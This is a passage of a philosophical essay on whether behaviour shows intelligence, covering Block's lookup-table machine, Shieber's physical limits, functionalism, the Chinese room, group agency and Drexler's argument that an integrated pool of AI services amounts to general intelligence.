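The obvious complaint is that nobody could build the machine. Block cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also described a more economical machine that stores its replies as a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, the tree has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. That is a huge saving, and the machine is still impossible to build.

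Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly is about the concept of intelligence, so one coherent case of the capacity without intelligence refutes it, even if the laws of physics prevent anyone from building the machine. Commenting on a web forum as NedBlock (2010), he readily agreed that the machine was physically impossible and repeated that his point was conceptual.

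In 1981 Block suggested that the machine might still be physically possible, because matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, and the machine's tapes could then fit into a space the size of a human head. He also noted that the machine converses far better than it needs to. Real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test, so a much smaller set of stored replies, supplemented by tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people.

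Another objection is that the machine works only because the test has a fixed length. A machine with an hour of tape cannot continue into a second hour. Block pointed out that people have limits too, and that few could get through a test lasting ninety years. His critic could answer that a person with unlimited memory who never died or got bored would carry on indefinitely, whereas the machine would still run out of tape. Block agreed. But to describe this difference, the critic has to distinguish a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motives, and a behaviourist isn't supposed to consider any of them.

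### Intelligence without an explosion

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed changing the criterion so that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work by, say, ten. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert such an explosion. Dennett's criterion excludes the lookup machine, whose tapes grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

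Block replied that accepting the new criterion means accepting psychologism, because the criterion includes a condition on internal processing. This seems right. The condition is mild, and brains, neural networks and Martians could all meet it, but one can't state it by listing inputs and outputs.

He also thought the condition was hard to pin down. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans might fail, since our methods may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a lookup machine that is economical enough might qualify. And the condition might not exclude every unintelligent device. Block imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It could avoid the explosion because it solves the same equations over and over, but he thought it would simulate you doing philosophy without doing philosophy itself. He was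 more tentative about a robot that uses a theory of your psychology in the same way. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his remarks about that robot went too far.

Several later writers have nonetheless added conditions on size or efficiency. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson grants that a finite table could cover every conversation people would realistically have, but stresses that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the conversation's length. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) proposes barring machines with more than about ten times a human's memory from the Turing test. An examiner could enforce that rule without knowing how the machine uses its memory, so Pruss concedes less to Block than Dennett does.

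*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) includes efficiency in its measure of intelligence. It scores a lookup table by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries by the total number of bits stored. A table with 1,000 entries of 10 bits each scores about 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001, and one with a million such entries scores about 0.000002. A table that covered every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and score practically zero, however good its replies were. This result matches Block's conclusion that such a table is not intelligent, but calculating the score requires information about the system's internals.

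### Two ways to resist

Nearly everyone who hears the argument agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argued that they agree too quickly. If scientists one day wrote a program that accurately modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the program's reply for every possible conversation. Programmers make a similar optimisation on a small scale when they replace a slow calculation with a table of its results. McDermott thinks that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the optimised table version with them too. He suspects that people are misled by looking at the trivial program that searches the table, when they should compare a person with the whole table.

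His example weakens Block's remark about the programmers, because nobody has to think up the replies. It is weaker evidence that the table thinks. Looking up a product isn't multiplying, even if somebody multiplied to fill in the table. But we could convert the program into a table by replacing one small calculation at a time with a lookup. Its replies would never change, and it is hard to say at which step the intelligence would disappear. Perhaps it would fade gradually, and Block's example seems so clear because it is the extreme case, in which lookups have replaced every calculation.

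A behaviourist could instead agree that the machine is unintelligent. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argued that it lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, and that Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he held that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Ben-Yami could appeal to some differences in behaviour. Aunt Bertha can talk about this morning's news and carry on after the hour is up, whereas the machine can do so only if its programmers keep adding to the tapes. So it doesn't match her in all her potential behaviour, and Block conceded that he hadn't shown quite what he said he would. But these differences seem to be only symptoms of the machine's lack of intelligence. If the programmers doubled the length of the tapes, the machine could talk for two hours but would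 be no more intelligent. Ben-Yami's reply succeeds only if there is a difference in behaviour that longer tapes could never remove and that explains why the machine is unintelligent.

### Passing within the limits of physics

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that passing a Turing test therefore can't prove intelligence by logic alone. He argues that passing can still come so close to proof that the difference has no practical importance.

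He starts with the difference between passing some tests and having a general capacity. Suppose someone throws darts at random at a black board with a red patch, and three-quarters of them land on red. After four darts, the patch could easily be small, but after a thousand, it almost certainly covers more than half of the board. The same reasoning applies to conversations if the examiner picks them at random. Suppose a system has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, and passes if it does so in at least three-quarters of the sample. With 100 conversations, a system without the capacity has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing. With 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷.

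The questions are not known in advance, so a machine that relies on stored replies can reach this standard only by storing replies for about half of everything an examiner might ask. Shieber calculated how long a conversation has to be before that becomes physically impossible. He put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is roughly 2⁶⁷⁰. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more possible 670-character conversations than bits to store them. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of about 800 words would be long enough.

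*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) tightens the limit further. Replies stored at the far end of the universe would take billions of years to arrive, and allowing for this cuts the longest possible test from 37 seconds to about 27. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, would hold enough replies for a test of less than six seconds. Infinitely divisible matter would not remove the limit because, according to work in quantum gravity, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold.

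These calculations don't refute Block's conceptual point, and they address only one way of cheating. A compact program might instead combine a modest memory with unintelligent tricks, or secretly pass the questions to a person. Shieber also acknowledges that some other argument against the test may succeed. But an examiner who talks to a machine for an hour, on any subject she likes, can be practically certain that it isn't looking up whole conversations.

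If Block is right, the behavioural criterion fails as a definition of intelligence and as a sufficient condition that holds in every possible case. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think Turing needed to claim only that any machine that does well on his test in the *actual* world thinks. This may be true, but supporting it requires evidence about which unintelligent mechanisms could really exist. Block's argument does not affect the claim that passing the test is evidence of intelligence. That claim also accounts for his example, because good conversation is normally strong evidence of intelligence, but discovering the tapes cancels that evidence.

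### Language models and memorisation

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner remarked that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment come to life. It converses on almost any subject, and its developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. It may be a version of Blockhead whose replies come from internet text instead of from programmers.

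The claim that language models are lookup tables is false if taken literally. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity for memorising. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a table of products up to 12 × 12, which can't supply the answer to 13 × 12.

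We can judge Block's machine unintelligent because we know how it chooses its next sentence. We would need to know something comparable about a language model to dismiss it in the same way. Saying that the models only predict the next fragment of text isn't enough, because it describes the task engineers trained them on and leaves open how they do it.

A more careful sceptic says that the models succeed on problems close to their training examples and fail on those further away. Millière and Buckner take this seriously, because small changes in the wording of a task sometimes ruin a model's performance. Examiners can test for this weakness with problems unlike anything in the training data. In one experiment Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences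 where many words separated them. When other researchers erased the information about singular and plural from inside a model, its verb agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model was using that information.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein discuss an even clearer case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Researchers trained a network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised the answers to its training examples, then developed a general method for working them out, and finally got rid of the memorised answers. Tests on the training examples alone couldn't have shown whether the network had memorised the answers or could add, but testing it on new sums or examining its internal processing could.

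## Functionalism and minds made of many parts

If Block is right that internal processing matters, we need to know which differences in processing matter. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, so for them only differences in causal organisation matter. They can therefore reject some systems that a behaviourist would accept, but they may also have to accept some very strange ones, including a mind spread over a whole country.

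### Same coins, same Cokes

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), introduced the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states:

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

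The Coke machine's table tells us only how the machine gets into state 2 and what happens next. The state itself could be a raised lever or an electric charge. Nobody thinks a Coke machine wants anything, but the simplest functionalist theory describes minds in the same way, using a vastly larger table whose states include beliefs, desires and pains.

Suppose a second machine records every coin it has ever received and looks up the right response to the whole series. Both machines give the same Cokes and the same change for any series of coins, so a behaviourist has no reason to distinguish them. But after two nickels the first machine is back in its starting state, while the second is in a state it has never been in before. Their internal states cause one another in different patterns, and most functionalists think such differences can matter to whether something has a mind. They can therefore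 deny that Block's lookup machine has one, no matter how well it talks.

Some functionalists disagree. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends input-output functionalism, the view that only the relation between the signals entering a brain and those leaving it matters. On this view, a robot controlled by an enormous set of spreadsheets would have a mind if its artificial brain responded to every signal as a human brain does. Pelczar says the dominant view is stricter and holds that the wiring in between matters too.

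Functionalism is mainly a theory of particular mental states, but it also suggests an account of intelligence. In 1981 Block wrote that intelligence is plausibly a second-order property, meaning that to be intelligent is to have other mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. If so, a composite system is intelligent only if it has states that interact in roughly these ways, and it doesn't matter where those states are located.

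### Octopuses and detachable brains

In the 1960s, many philosophers thought that pain was a physical state of the brain. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam pointed out that supporters of this view have to find a physical and chemical state that occurs in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and that could never occur in a creature unable to feel pain. It would also have to occur in any aliens that feel pain. If even one mental state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, the theory that all mental states are brain states would be false.

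Functionalists avoid this difficulty because they require only that something in each animal plays the same causal role. Philosophers call the possibility that different physical things could play the same role multiple realisability. It involves more than a difference of materials. As Block noted, wood and metal can have the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average energy. It is much harder to think of a physical property shared by every possible device described by the Coke table and by nothing else.

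Multiple realisability leaves room for distributed systems, because the definition of a causal role doesn't limit how many objects fill it or how far apart they are. Block imagined a future in which people send their brains away for cleaning and stay connected to them by radio. A customer could go to work while her brain was being cleaned, and nobody would say she had stopped thinking. If her brain could be ten miles from her hands, it is hard to see why her memory couldn't be ten miles from the rest of her brain, as long as the signals still arrived.

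However, this shows only that a distributed mind is possible. Whether some actual collection of parts is one depends on what the parts do.

### A swarm of bees

Putnam didn't want functionalism to imply that a collection such as a swarm of bees could be a single thing in pain. He therefore proposed that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation required for feeling pain.

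Block thought this condition was ad hoc, and its exact wording creates problems. If it excludes a system only when every part is sentient, it fails to exclude a robot with a crowd of people in its head, because the robot's arms aren't sentient. If it excludes a system when any part is sentient, it implies that pregnant women can't feel pain. Block tried a better version, which excludes a system only if its sentient parts are crucial to its organisation.

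He then gave a counterexample to that version. In a distant part of the universe, people smaller than our elementary particles build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them to imitate ordinary matter. You arrive, grow food there and breathe the air. After a few years, your body consists mostly of these ships. Your synapses work as before, so it seems absurd to say that you can no longer feel pain, although your organisation now depends on what countless sentient pilots do.

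Putnam's exclusion therefore looks unprincipled, even if his verdict on bees is right. A better reason for that verdict may be that a swarm lacks the right organisation, and this reason wouldn't rule out every system whose parts have minds.

The exclusion is also about pain, and it would make little sense as a rule about general intelligence. None of the four programs in the pool from the opening example is generally intelligent, so the rule wouldn't exclude the pool. But if the company replaced all four with more capable, generally intelligent programs, the rule would exclude it. A criterion based on capability shouldn't disqualify a system because every part of it improved.

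### A nation as a brain

Block's best-known objection to functionalism uses people as the parts. Suppose a table like the Coke machine's, but far larger, describes your mind. The government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and responsibility for one square of the table. Satellites display a letter that stands for the system's current state. One citizen's whole job might be to wait until the letter is G and a certain input arrives, then send a certain output and change the letter to M. The radios connect the citizens to an artificial body, which for an hour behaves just as you would.

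According to functionalism, the system has your mental states during that hour. Block doubted this, and especially doubted that the system had qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain or seeing red. If the system is in the state that functionalists identify with pain but feels no pain, then functionalism is wrong about what pain is.

According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland calculated that representing the mind's complexity would take at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people. No one can picture such a crowd, which weakens any appeal to intuition about it. A later version of the Chinese nation example needs far fewer people because each citizen imitates one neuron, phoning certain numbers when certain other numbers ring.

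Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) discuss this later version in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* and suggest that our doubts come from the system's size. A microbe-sized philosopher travelling through a human brain would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and might wrongly insist that there could be no intelligence there.

Block admitted that brain tissue also seems unlikely to produce feelings. But we know that we have both brains and feelings, so we know brains can produce them. We have no such evidence about the nation. We can't infer pain from its artificial body's wincing, because its designers built it to wince as we do.

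This reply is reasonable for pain but not for intelligence. Block himself treated beliefs differently from qualia. Two people could function identically even if grass looked to one the way fire hydrants look to the other, but it is hard to imagine them functioning identically with different beliefs. If one believed that the bridge is safe and the road is closed, and the other believed the reverse, they should act differently in some situation. Block also allowed that if a crowd reproduced the processes described by a true scientific psychology, and not just those described by common sense, there would be good reason to credit it with beliefs. The nation's capability is not in dispute, since Block stipulates that it does whatever you would do.

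Some functionalists defend the claim that the nation is intelligent by comparing it to a close friend who turns out to have a crowd in his head. They say he would be no less intelligent, because his behaviour would be the same. Block pointed out in 1981 that his lookup machine undermines this defence, which relies on behaviour alone. Functionalists should appeal to the crowd's organisation instead.

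### The man and the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against a different claim, that a computer with the right program literally understands. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The rules tell him which symbols to send back, identifying each one only by its shape. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand either.

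The systems reply is that Searle is wrong to focus on the man, who is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. The whole system understands Chinese, according to this reply. Searle found it barely credible that adding bits of paper to a man could produce understanding. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, talk of "bits of paper" hides the point of the reply, which depends on a distinction between levels.

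Searle's main response was to imagine the man without the room. The man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle argued that the system can't either, because it contains nothing that isn't in him.

This last step is doubtful. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the man to an Apple computer that emulates a Windows machine. The Apple operating system carries out all the calculations, but it can't report which menus are open in the emulated Windows, although Windows can. In the same way, a man might run a second mind without access to what that mind knew.

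Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two aren't remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough.

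Neither side has proved its case. The Windows comparison shows that a system can have information that whatever runs it can't report, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree with Searle that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, because it can respond to the word for "book" but not to a book. They say, however, that if the room controlled a robot that could see, move and talk its way around Hong Kong, someone other than the man would understand Chinese. Searle could answer that signals from the robot's cameras are just more symbols to the man in the room.

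For AI services, Searle's argument challenges their understanding, not their capability, since he grants that the answers are perfect. He held that running a program is never enough for understanding, so his objection applies as much to one large model as to a pool of small ones.

### Groups with views of their own

Companies, courts and governments are more familiar systems with minded parts. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some of them are agents, meaning that they have states that represent how things are, states that represent how they would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. He reasons that economists and political scientists can't explain what companies and governments do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to think that they are. The pedestrians on a street aren't a group agent, because treating them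 as one explains nothing. Even when people cooperate, as when workers strike or villagers build something together, the only agents may be the individuals.

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit use the discursive dilemma to argue that a group's beliefs are not just a summary of its members' beliefs. Suppose three engineers agree to launch a spacecraft if and only if the heat shield is sound and the weather is clear.

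| Engineer | Is the shield sound? | Is the weather clear? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's views are consistent, but the group, voting by majority, accepts both conditions for launching and rejects the launch. If the group wants consistent views, it can't settle every question by majority vote. It could vote only on the two conditions and draw the conclusion from the results, but then it would decide to launch even though two of its three members oppose launching.

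The group can even decide to launch when none of its members thinks it should. Suppose there is a third condition, that the engine works, and each engineer doubts a different condition. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the group decides to launch.

The group's view still depends entirely on what the members think. But to work it out, we need to know their answers to all the questions and how the group combines them, not just their opinions about the launch. This case is good evidence that a group's judgments can differ from its members', but not that they are better. If the shield is faulty, Ben and Cara were right to vote against the launch, and the group's procedure has led it to disaster. The group could also be consistent by letting Ana decide everything, but then it would have no views of its own.

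Some philosophers still question whether groups are agents. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello.

List extends his account to AI by treating group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. He appeals to the functionalist idea that the same kind of agency can exist in animals, machines and organisations. But he notes that a company's attitudes depend from moment to moment on those of the people who make it up, whereas a robot's designers only cause it to exist. A pool of AI services is more like a company than a robot in this respect, because its programs make up the whole.

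Agency and general intelligence are different, however. A simple robot can meet List's three conditions yet do very little. List's account makes it more plausible that a set of programs could have judgments and act on them, but it doesn't show how broad the set's abilities are.

### More than a shared network

Suppose the company that runs the pool gives customers only a directory. A customer asks the physics program how hot a spacecraft will get on re-entry, copies the answer into the spacecraft program and asks the conversation program to explain the design. All the programs are on one network, but nothing that happens in one affects another unless the customer passes on the result. A functionalist would have little reason to call them one system, just as a billion Chinese citizens with radios wouldn't be a copy of your mind if they had no instructions about whom to call.

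The company could instead add an orchestrator, a component that divides up each task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The physics program calculates a peak temperature of 1,600 degrees and records it where the other programs can read it. The spacecraft program chooses a heat shield to match. When the customer asks for a steeper descent, the physics program changes the figure to 1,900 degrees, and the spacecraft program replaces the shield without anyone telling it to. The recorded temperature now plays part of the role of a belief, because it changes in response to new information and affects what the system does next.

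The programs need some shared state of this kind so that information from one part reaches the others when it should affect what they do. This does not have to be a central database. In Block's nation, it was a single letter displayed by satellite, and programs could also pass information to one another in messages.

The causal links also have to hold in cases that never arise. Block stressed that a system's organisation depends on what it would have done if its inputs or states had been different. An engineer can test this in the spacecraft program by changing the recorded temperature. If the program chose the right shield by luck, its choice would stay the same.

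The roles have to be stable in the same sense, but the parts that fill them can change. The organisation survives if the company replaces its physics program overnight with another that responds to the same requests and supplies the same kinds of result. Even a program that is better at physics would break the organisation if it recorded temperatures in a format that the spacecraft program can't read.

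Functionalists disagree about how closely such an organisation would have to resemble a human mind. Block argued that a loose requirement would attribute minds to systems that have none, while a strict one would exclude creatures that have minds but think differently from us. This problem matters less when the question is only whether the pool has general intelligence, which doesn't require human beliefs or feelings. The programs do have to use one another's results well enough to complete tasks that none of them could complete alone.

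## Drexler's case that a system of AI services is a general intelligence

AI programs that use one another's results can do more together than any of them can alone, but perhaps only on tasks their designers foresaw. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler considers pools of programs that can also build new programs for tasks nobody foresaw. He argues that such a pool, if broad and well coordinated, is itself a general intelligence, even if nothing in it is an all-purpose agent.

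Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom also worked. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), like much of the debate about AI risk at the time, treated advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. Drexler thought this picture relied too much on an analogy with humans. Because the only high-level intelligence we know belongs to minds, he argued, people imagine AI filling a "mind-shaped slot". Bostrom had warned that human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds, and Drexler added that the same is true of minds among all possible intelligent systems.

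### From tasks to general intelligence

The pool of four programs in the opening example comes, with small changes, from Drexler's report. He wrote that "one would be inclined to say" that a coordinated pool with roughly these abilities was general, high-level AI. An inclination to say something isn't an argument, but he gives one elsewhere in the report. It has four premises:

1. What matters about an AI system's intelligence is what the system can do.
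2. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and so to perform new tasks.
3. A system that uses a capability for a client provides a service.
4. Developing a new service is itself a service.

He concludes that an integrated set of services is a general intelligence if it can keep extending itself to new tasks.

Drexler gives a practical argument for the first premise. People value AI for results such as driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent. Someone might build an AI with human-like aims out of scientific curiosity, but Drexler thinks that military and economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare require only those results.

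The third premise is mostly a definition, and it excludes some actions. A robot that pursued only its own ends might be very capable without providing a service to anyone. LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, defines an AI service more narrowly, as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Development can still be a service in this sense, because each job can have a budget and a deadline even if development continues indefinitely.

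The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. With people, learning to program seems quite different from programming a machine, because only the first happens inside a person's head. Drexler thinks this difference disappears in software, because a program can develop a capability by building another program that has it, without changing itself. Building the new program also breaks into tasks, such as interpreting the client's request, suggesting a design, asking for clarification, testing the result and upgrading it after complaints. Different programs can do these tasks, so none has to be good at everything.

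In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler argued that AI will be able to take over all of this work. He described the research and development that produces AI systems as "a bunch of tasks to automate", and reasoned that since AI will be able to automate human tasks, it will be able to automate these. The argument is valid, but it assumes that AI can eventually do every human task, which a sceptic about AGI needn't accept. Someone who expects a single self-improving AGI can hardly object, because that system would have to do AI research too, and putting the research inside one agent doesn't make it any simpler.

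Drexler said in a 2018 talk that the C in CAIS, or comprehensive AI services, "does the work of the G in AGI". He wanted a different name because people hear "AGI" and think of an agent. In the report he says that the two letters are equivalent by definition, so anyone who claims that an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS either misunderstands the model or thinks it is unworkable or incoherent. This makes part of his thesis true but uninformative, because a set of services that can do whatever an AGI could do is by definition as capable as an AGI. Whether any set of services could fit the definition is a harder question.

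### The expert who can't form new memories

In 1966 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Drexler objects that this definition, like Bostrom's later one, describes what a very able adult can do and leaves out learning. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, although she can't yet do much, and an expert intelligent for what he can already do.

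Drexler imagines an expert in science or engineering who can't form new long-term memories, because of a drug or a neurological defect. She might still solve problems brilliantly, and we would still recognise her intelligence. Software companies routinely separate competence from learning, which in people takes an impairment of this sort. A company can train a program, stop the training and release a version that does its job without changing. Even in reinforcement learning, where a reward signal strengthens successful behaviour, the trained program keeps behaving as it learnt to after the rewards stop.

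This distinction explains how a system can learn even if most of its components don't. Suppose the pool's spacecraft program chooses heat shields that are too thin for steep descents. The program is fixed, so it will make the same mistake every time. But if the pool records the failures and passes them to the program that builds AI systems, that program can train a corrected version and replace the old one. The pool can then choose heat shields that are thick enough for steep descents, even though no component has modified itself.

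Learning in this way can be much faster than learning from individual experience. Drexler's example is self-driving cars. A manufacturer can collect experience from every car it has sold, train one improved version, test it and send it to the whole fleet. With N cars, experience accumulates N times as fast, and the training cost per car falls to 1/N. If one car meets a certain hazard about once in 1,000 days, a fleet of 1,000 meets it about once a day. After the next update, even a car that has never met the hazard can deal with it.

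Chollet would attribute intelligence only to the component that learns and treat the others as its products, while Drexler attributes it to the whole system. The whole system seems the better candidate for general intelligence. The program that builds the others can't design a spacecraft until it has built a program that can, and the finished programs can't keep up with new demands without the program that built them.

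If general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, however, Drexler's expert has apparently lost it, yet he expects us to go on calling her intelligent. He could say that she is intelligent but no longer generally so, but it seems more accurate to say that she has lost only part of her ability to learn. She can still read an unfamiliar problem, work out a method and apply it in one afternoon, although she will have to start again the next day. A fixed program can have the same short-term flexibility. A language model, for instance, can pick up a new notation from a few examples in a conversation and use it until the conversation ends. Fixed components can therefore have some generality of their own, and the pool needs its development services for capabilities that have to last.

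### Tiles on a floor

Drexler expects a broad system to have many specialised components. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another, so people can learn them separately and at the same time. He thinks a single program able to do all four jobs would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where nobody could see them. He cites a 2017 translation system in which one component sent sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts had the same design but came to specialise in different features of syntax and meaning during training. This is good evidence that dividing the work can help, but weaker evidence for pools of services, because the developers trained all the experts together as parts of one network.

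A pool of thousands of services needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler pictures possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles contains tasks that no service can yet perform.

Drexler thinks the picture would be useful even as a metaphor, but he also suggests engineers could build it. Neural networks already represent images, sentences, molecules and products as vectors, which are lists of often hundreds of numbers. A well-trained network gives similar things similar vectors. It can also place different kinds of things in the same space, so that a photograph of a dish is near its recipe. A network could likewise learn to place each task near the services that perform it well. A task's position might reflect whether it involves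 vision or language, its subject, what form the answer should take and how quickly the client needs it.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. To calculate it, one scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the products. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

As a toy example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the first for how much a task depends on physics and the second for how much it depends on conversation. The pool has a physics service at (1, 0) and a conversation service at (0, 1), and it accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.9. A customer wants someone to explain re-entry heating and answer her questions about it. The network places this task at (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors already have length 1, so the similarities are:

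| Service | Calculation | Similarity | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.8 | No |
| Conversation (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 | No |

No existing service can take the task, so the pool passes it to a service that builds new services. Suppose that service builds a physics tutor at (0.8, 0.6). The tutor's similarity to the task is 1, so it takes the task. It can also take some tasks that it wasn't built for. Neither original service could have taken a request at (0.6, 0.8), which involves less physics and more talk, but the request's similarity to the tutor is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, a service can take tasks within about 26 degrees of its own direction. The two original services left a gap of about 38 degrees between them, and the tutor shrinks it to less than two degrees.

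However, the pool may not have needed a tutor. An orchestrator could have got the facts from the physics service and used the conversation service to explain them. That would work only if the task splits into those two parts, which a similarity score can't measure. Drexler allows for criteria besides similarity, and he expects high-level services to work largely by delegating to narrower ones. He reassessed the report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, where he called the tile picture relatively "flat" and said that more stable patterns of delegation were closer to current practice.

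Finding a match is quick even in a very large pool. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours from more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers.

When no existing service covers a task, the system takes much longer to respond because it must develop a new one. Drexler imagines layers of broader and more expensive services for this purpose. The first layer consists of metalearning systems, which use what they have learnt about learning to train a service for the new task. If the task is too unusual for them, it passes to research and development systems, which can look for new network designs, training methods and data. He treats each of these layers as a service that covers a very wide range of tasks but responds slowly the first time. Many narrow services,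 together with a reliable way of making more, can therefore cover as wide a range of tasks as one broad service.

### General intelligence without a general agent

Drexler describes the general ability to develop services as "not itself a thing or an agent". In the usual picture of AGI, one system has goals, performs tasks and improves itself, and the means of improvement are somewhere inside it. In CAIS, the work of improvement is visible, and components separate from the programs they produce carry it out. The pool of services improves in the same way that the AI research community makes progress, through the loosely connected work of many contributors.

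One of Drexler's reasons for not treating a pool as a single agent is that a client can deal with its members separately, for example by asking one program for a design and then asking its competitor to criticise it. Modelling the two as one entity assumes that she can't. This is a real structural difference, but it doesn't prove that a pool isn't an agent, because a journalist can question two departments of a company separately and List would still count some companies as agents. Drexler's conclusion requires only that a pool *can* be general without being an agent. He accepts that someone could combine services into a unitary AGI, and that closely connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

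Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of his articles, turns the point into a slogan, "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* objected that they did not understand these terms. The objection has some force, because an ability has to belong to something. To test whether a pool is generally intelligent, we still have to say which programs we are testing and how they work together. *AI Prospects*, from the same series, is clearer and frames AGI in terms of "extensible capabilities".

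### What "integrated" requires

Drexler requires the services to be integrated as well as numerous, which sounds like a condition on the system's internal structure. If it is, his argument isn't purely behavioural, and he has weak grounds for objecting when someone else requires a different structure, such as a single model.

But his descriptions also allow a behavioural reading. Drexler says that complete CAIS would include a service that coordinates the others and provides "a seamless interface" to them. On this reading, a set of services is integrated if a client can hand over a whole task and get back a finished result without organising the work herself. An examiner can check this from outside the system. A directory of programs would fail the test, but a set of services with a good orchestrator would pass, and so would a single model that can do everything.

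The behavioural reading makes Drexler's argument consistent, but also neutral about architecture. The argument can't show that a single agent would be less intelligent than a set of services, or a worse thing to build, so Drexler needs separate arguments about cost, practicality and safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler says that the ability to develop and coordinate general services amounts to general intelligence "by any behavioral definition". This doesn't answer Block, because someone who thinks that internal processing matters will want to know how the services produce their answers.

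### Promising an ability and having one

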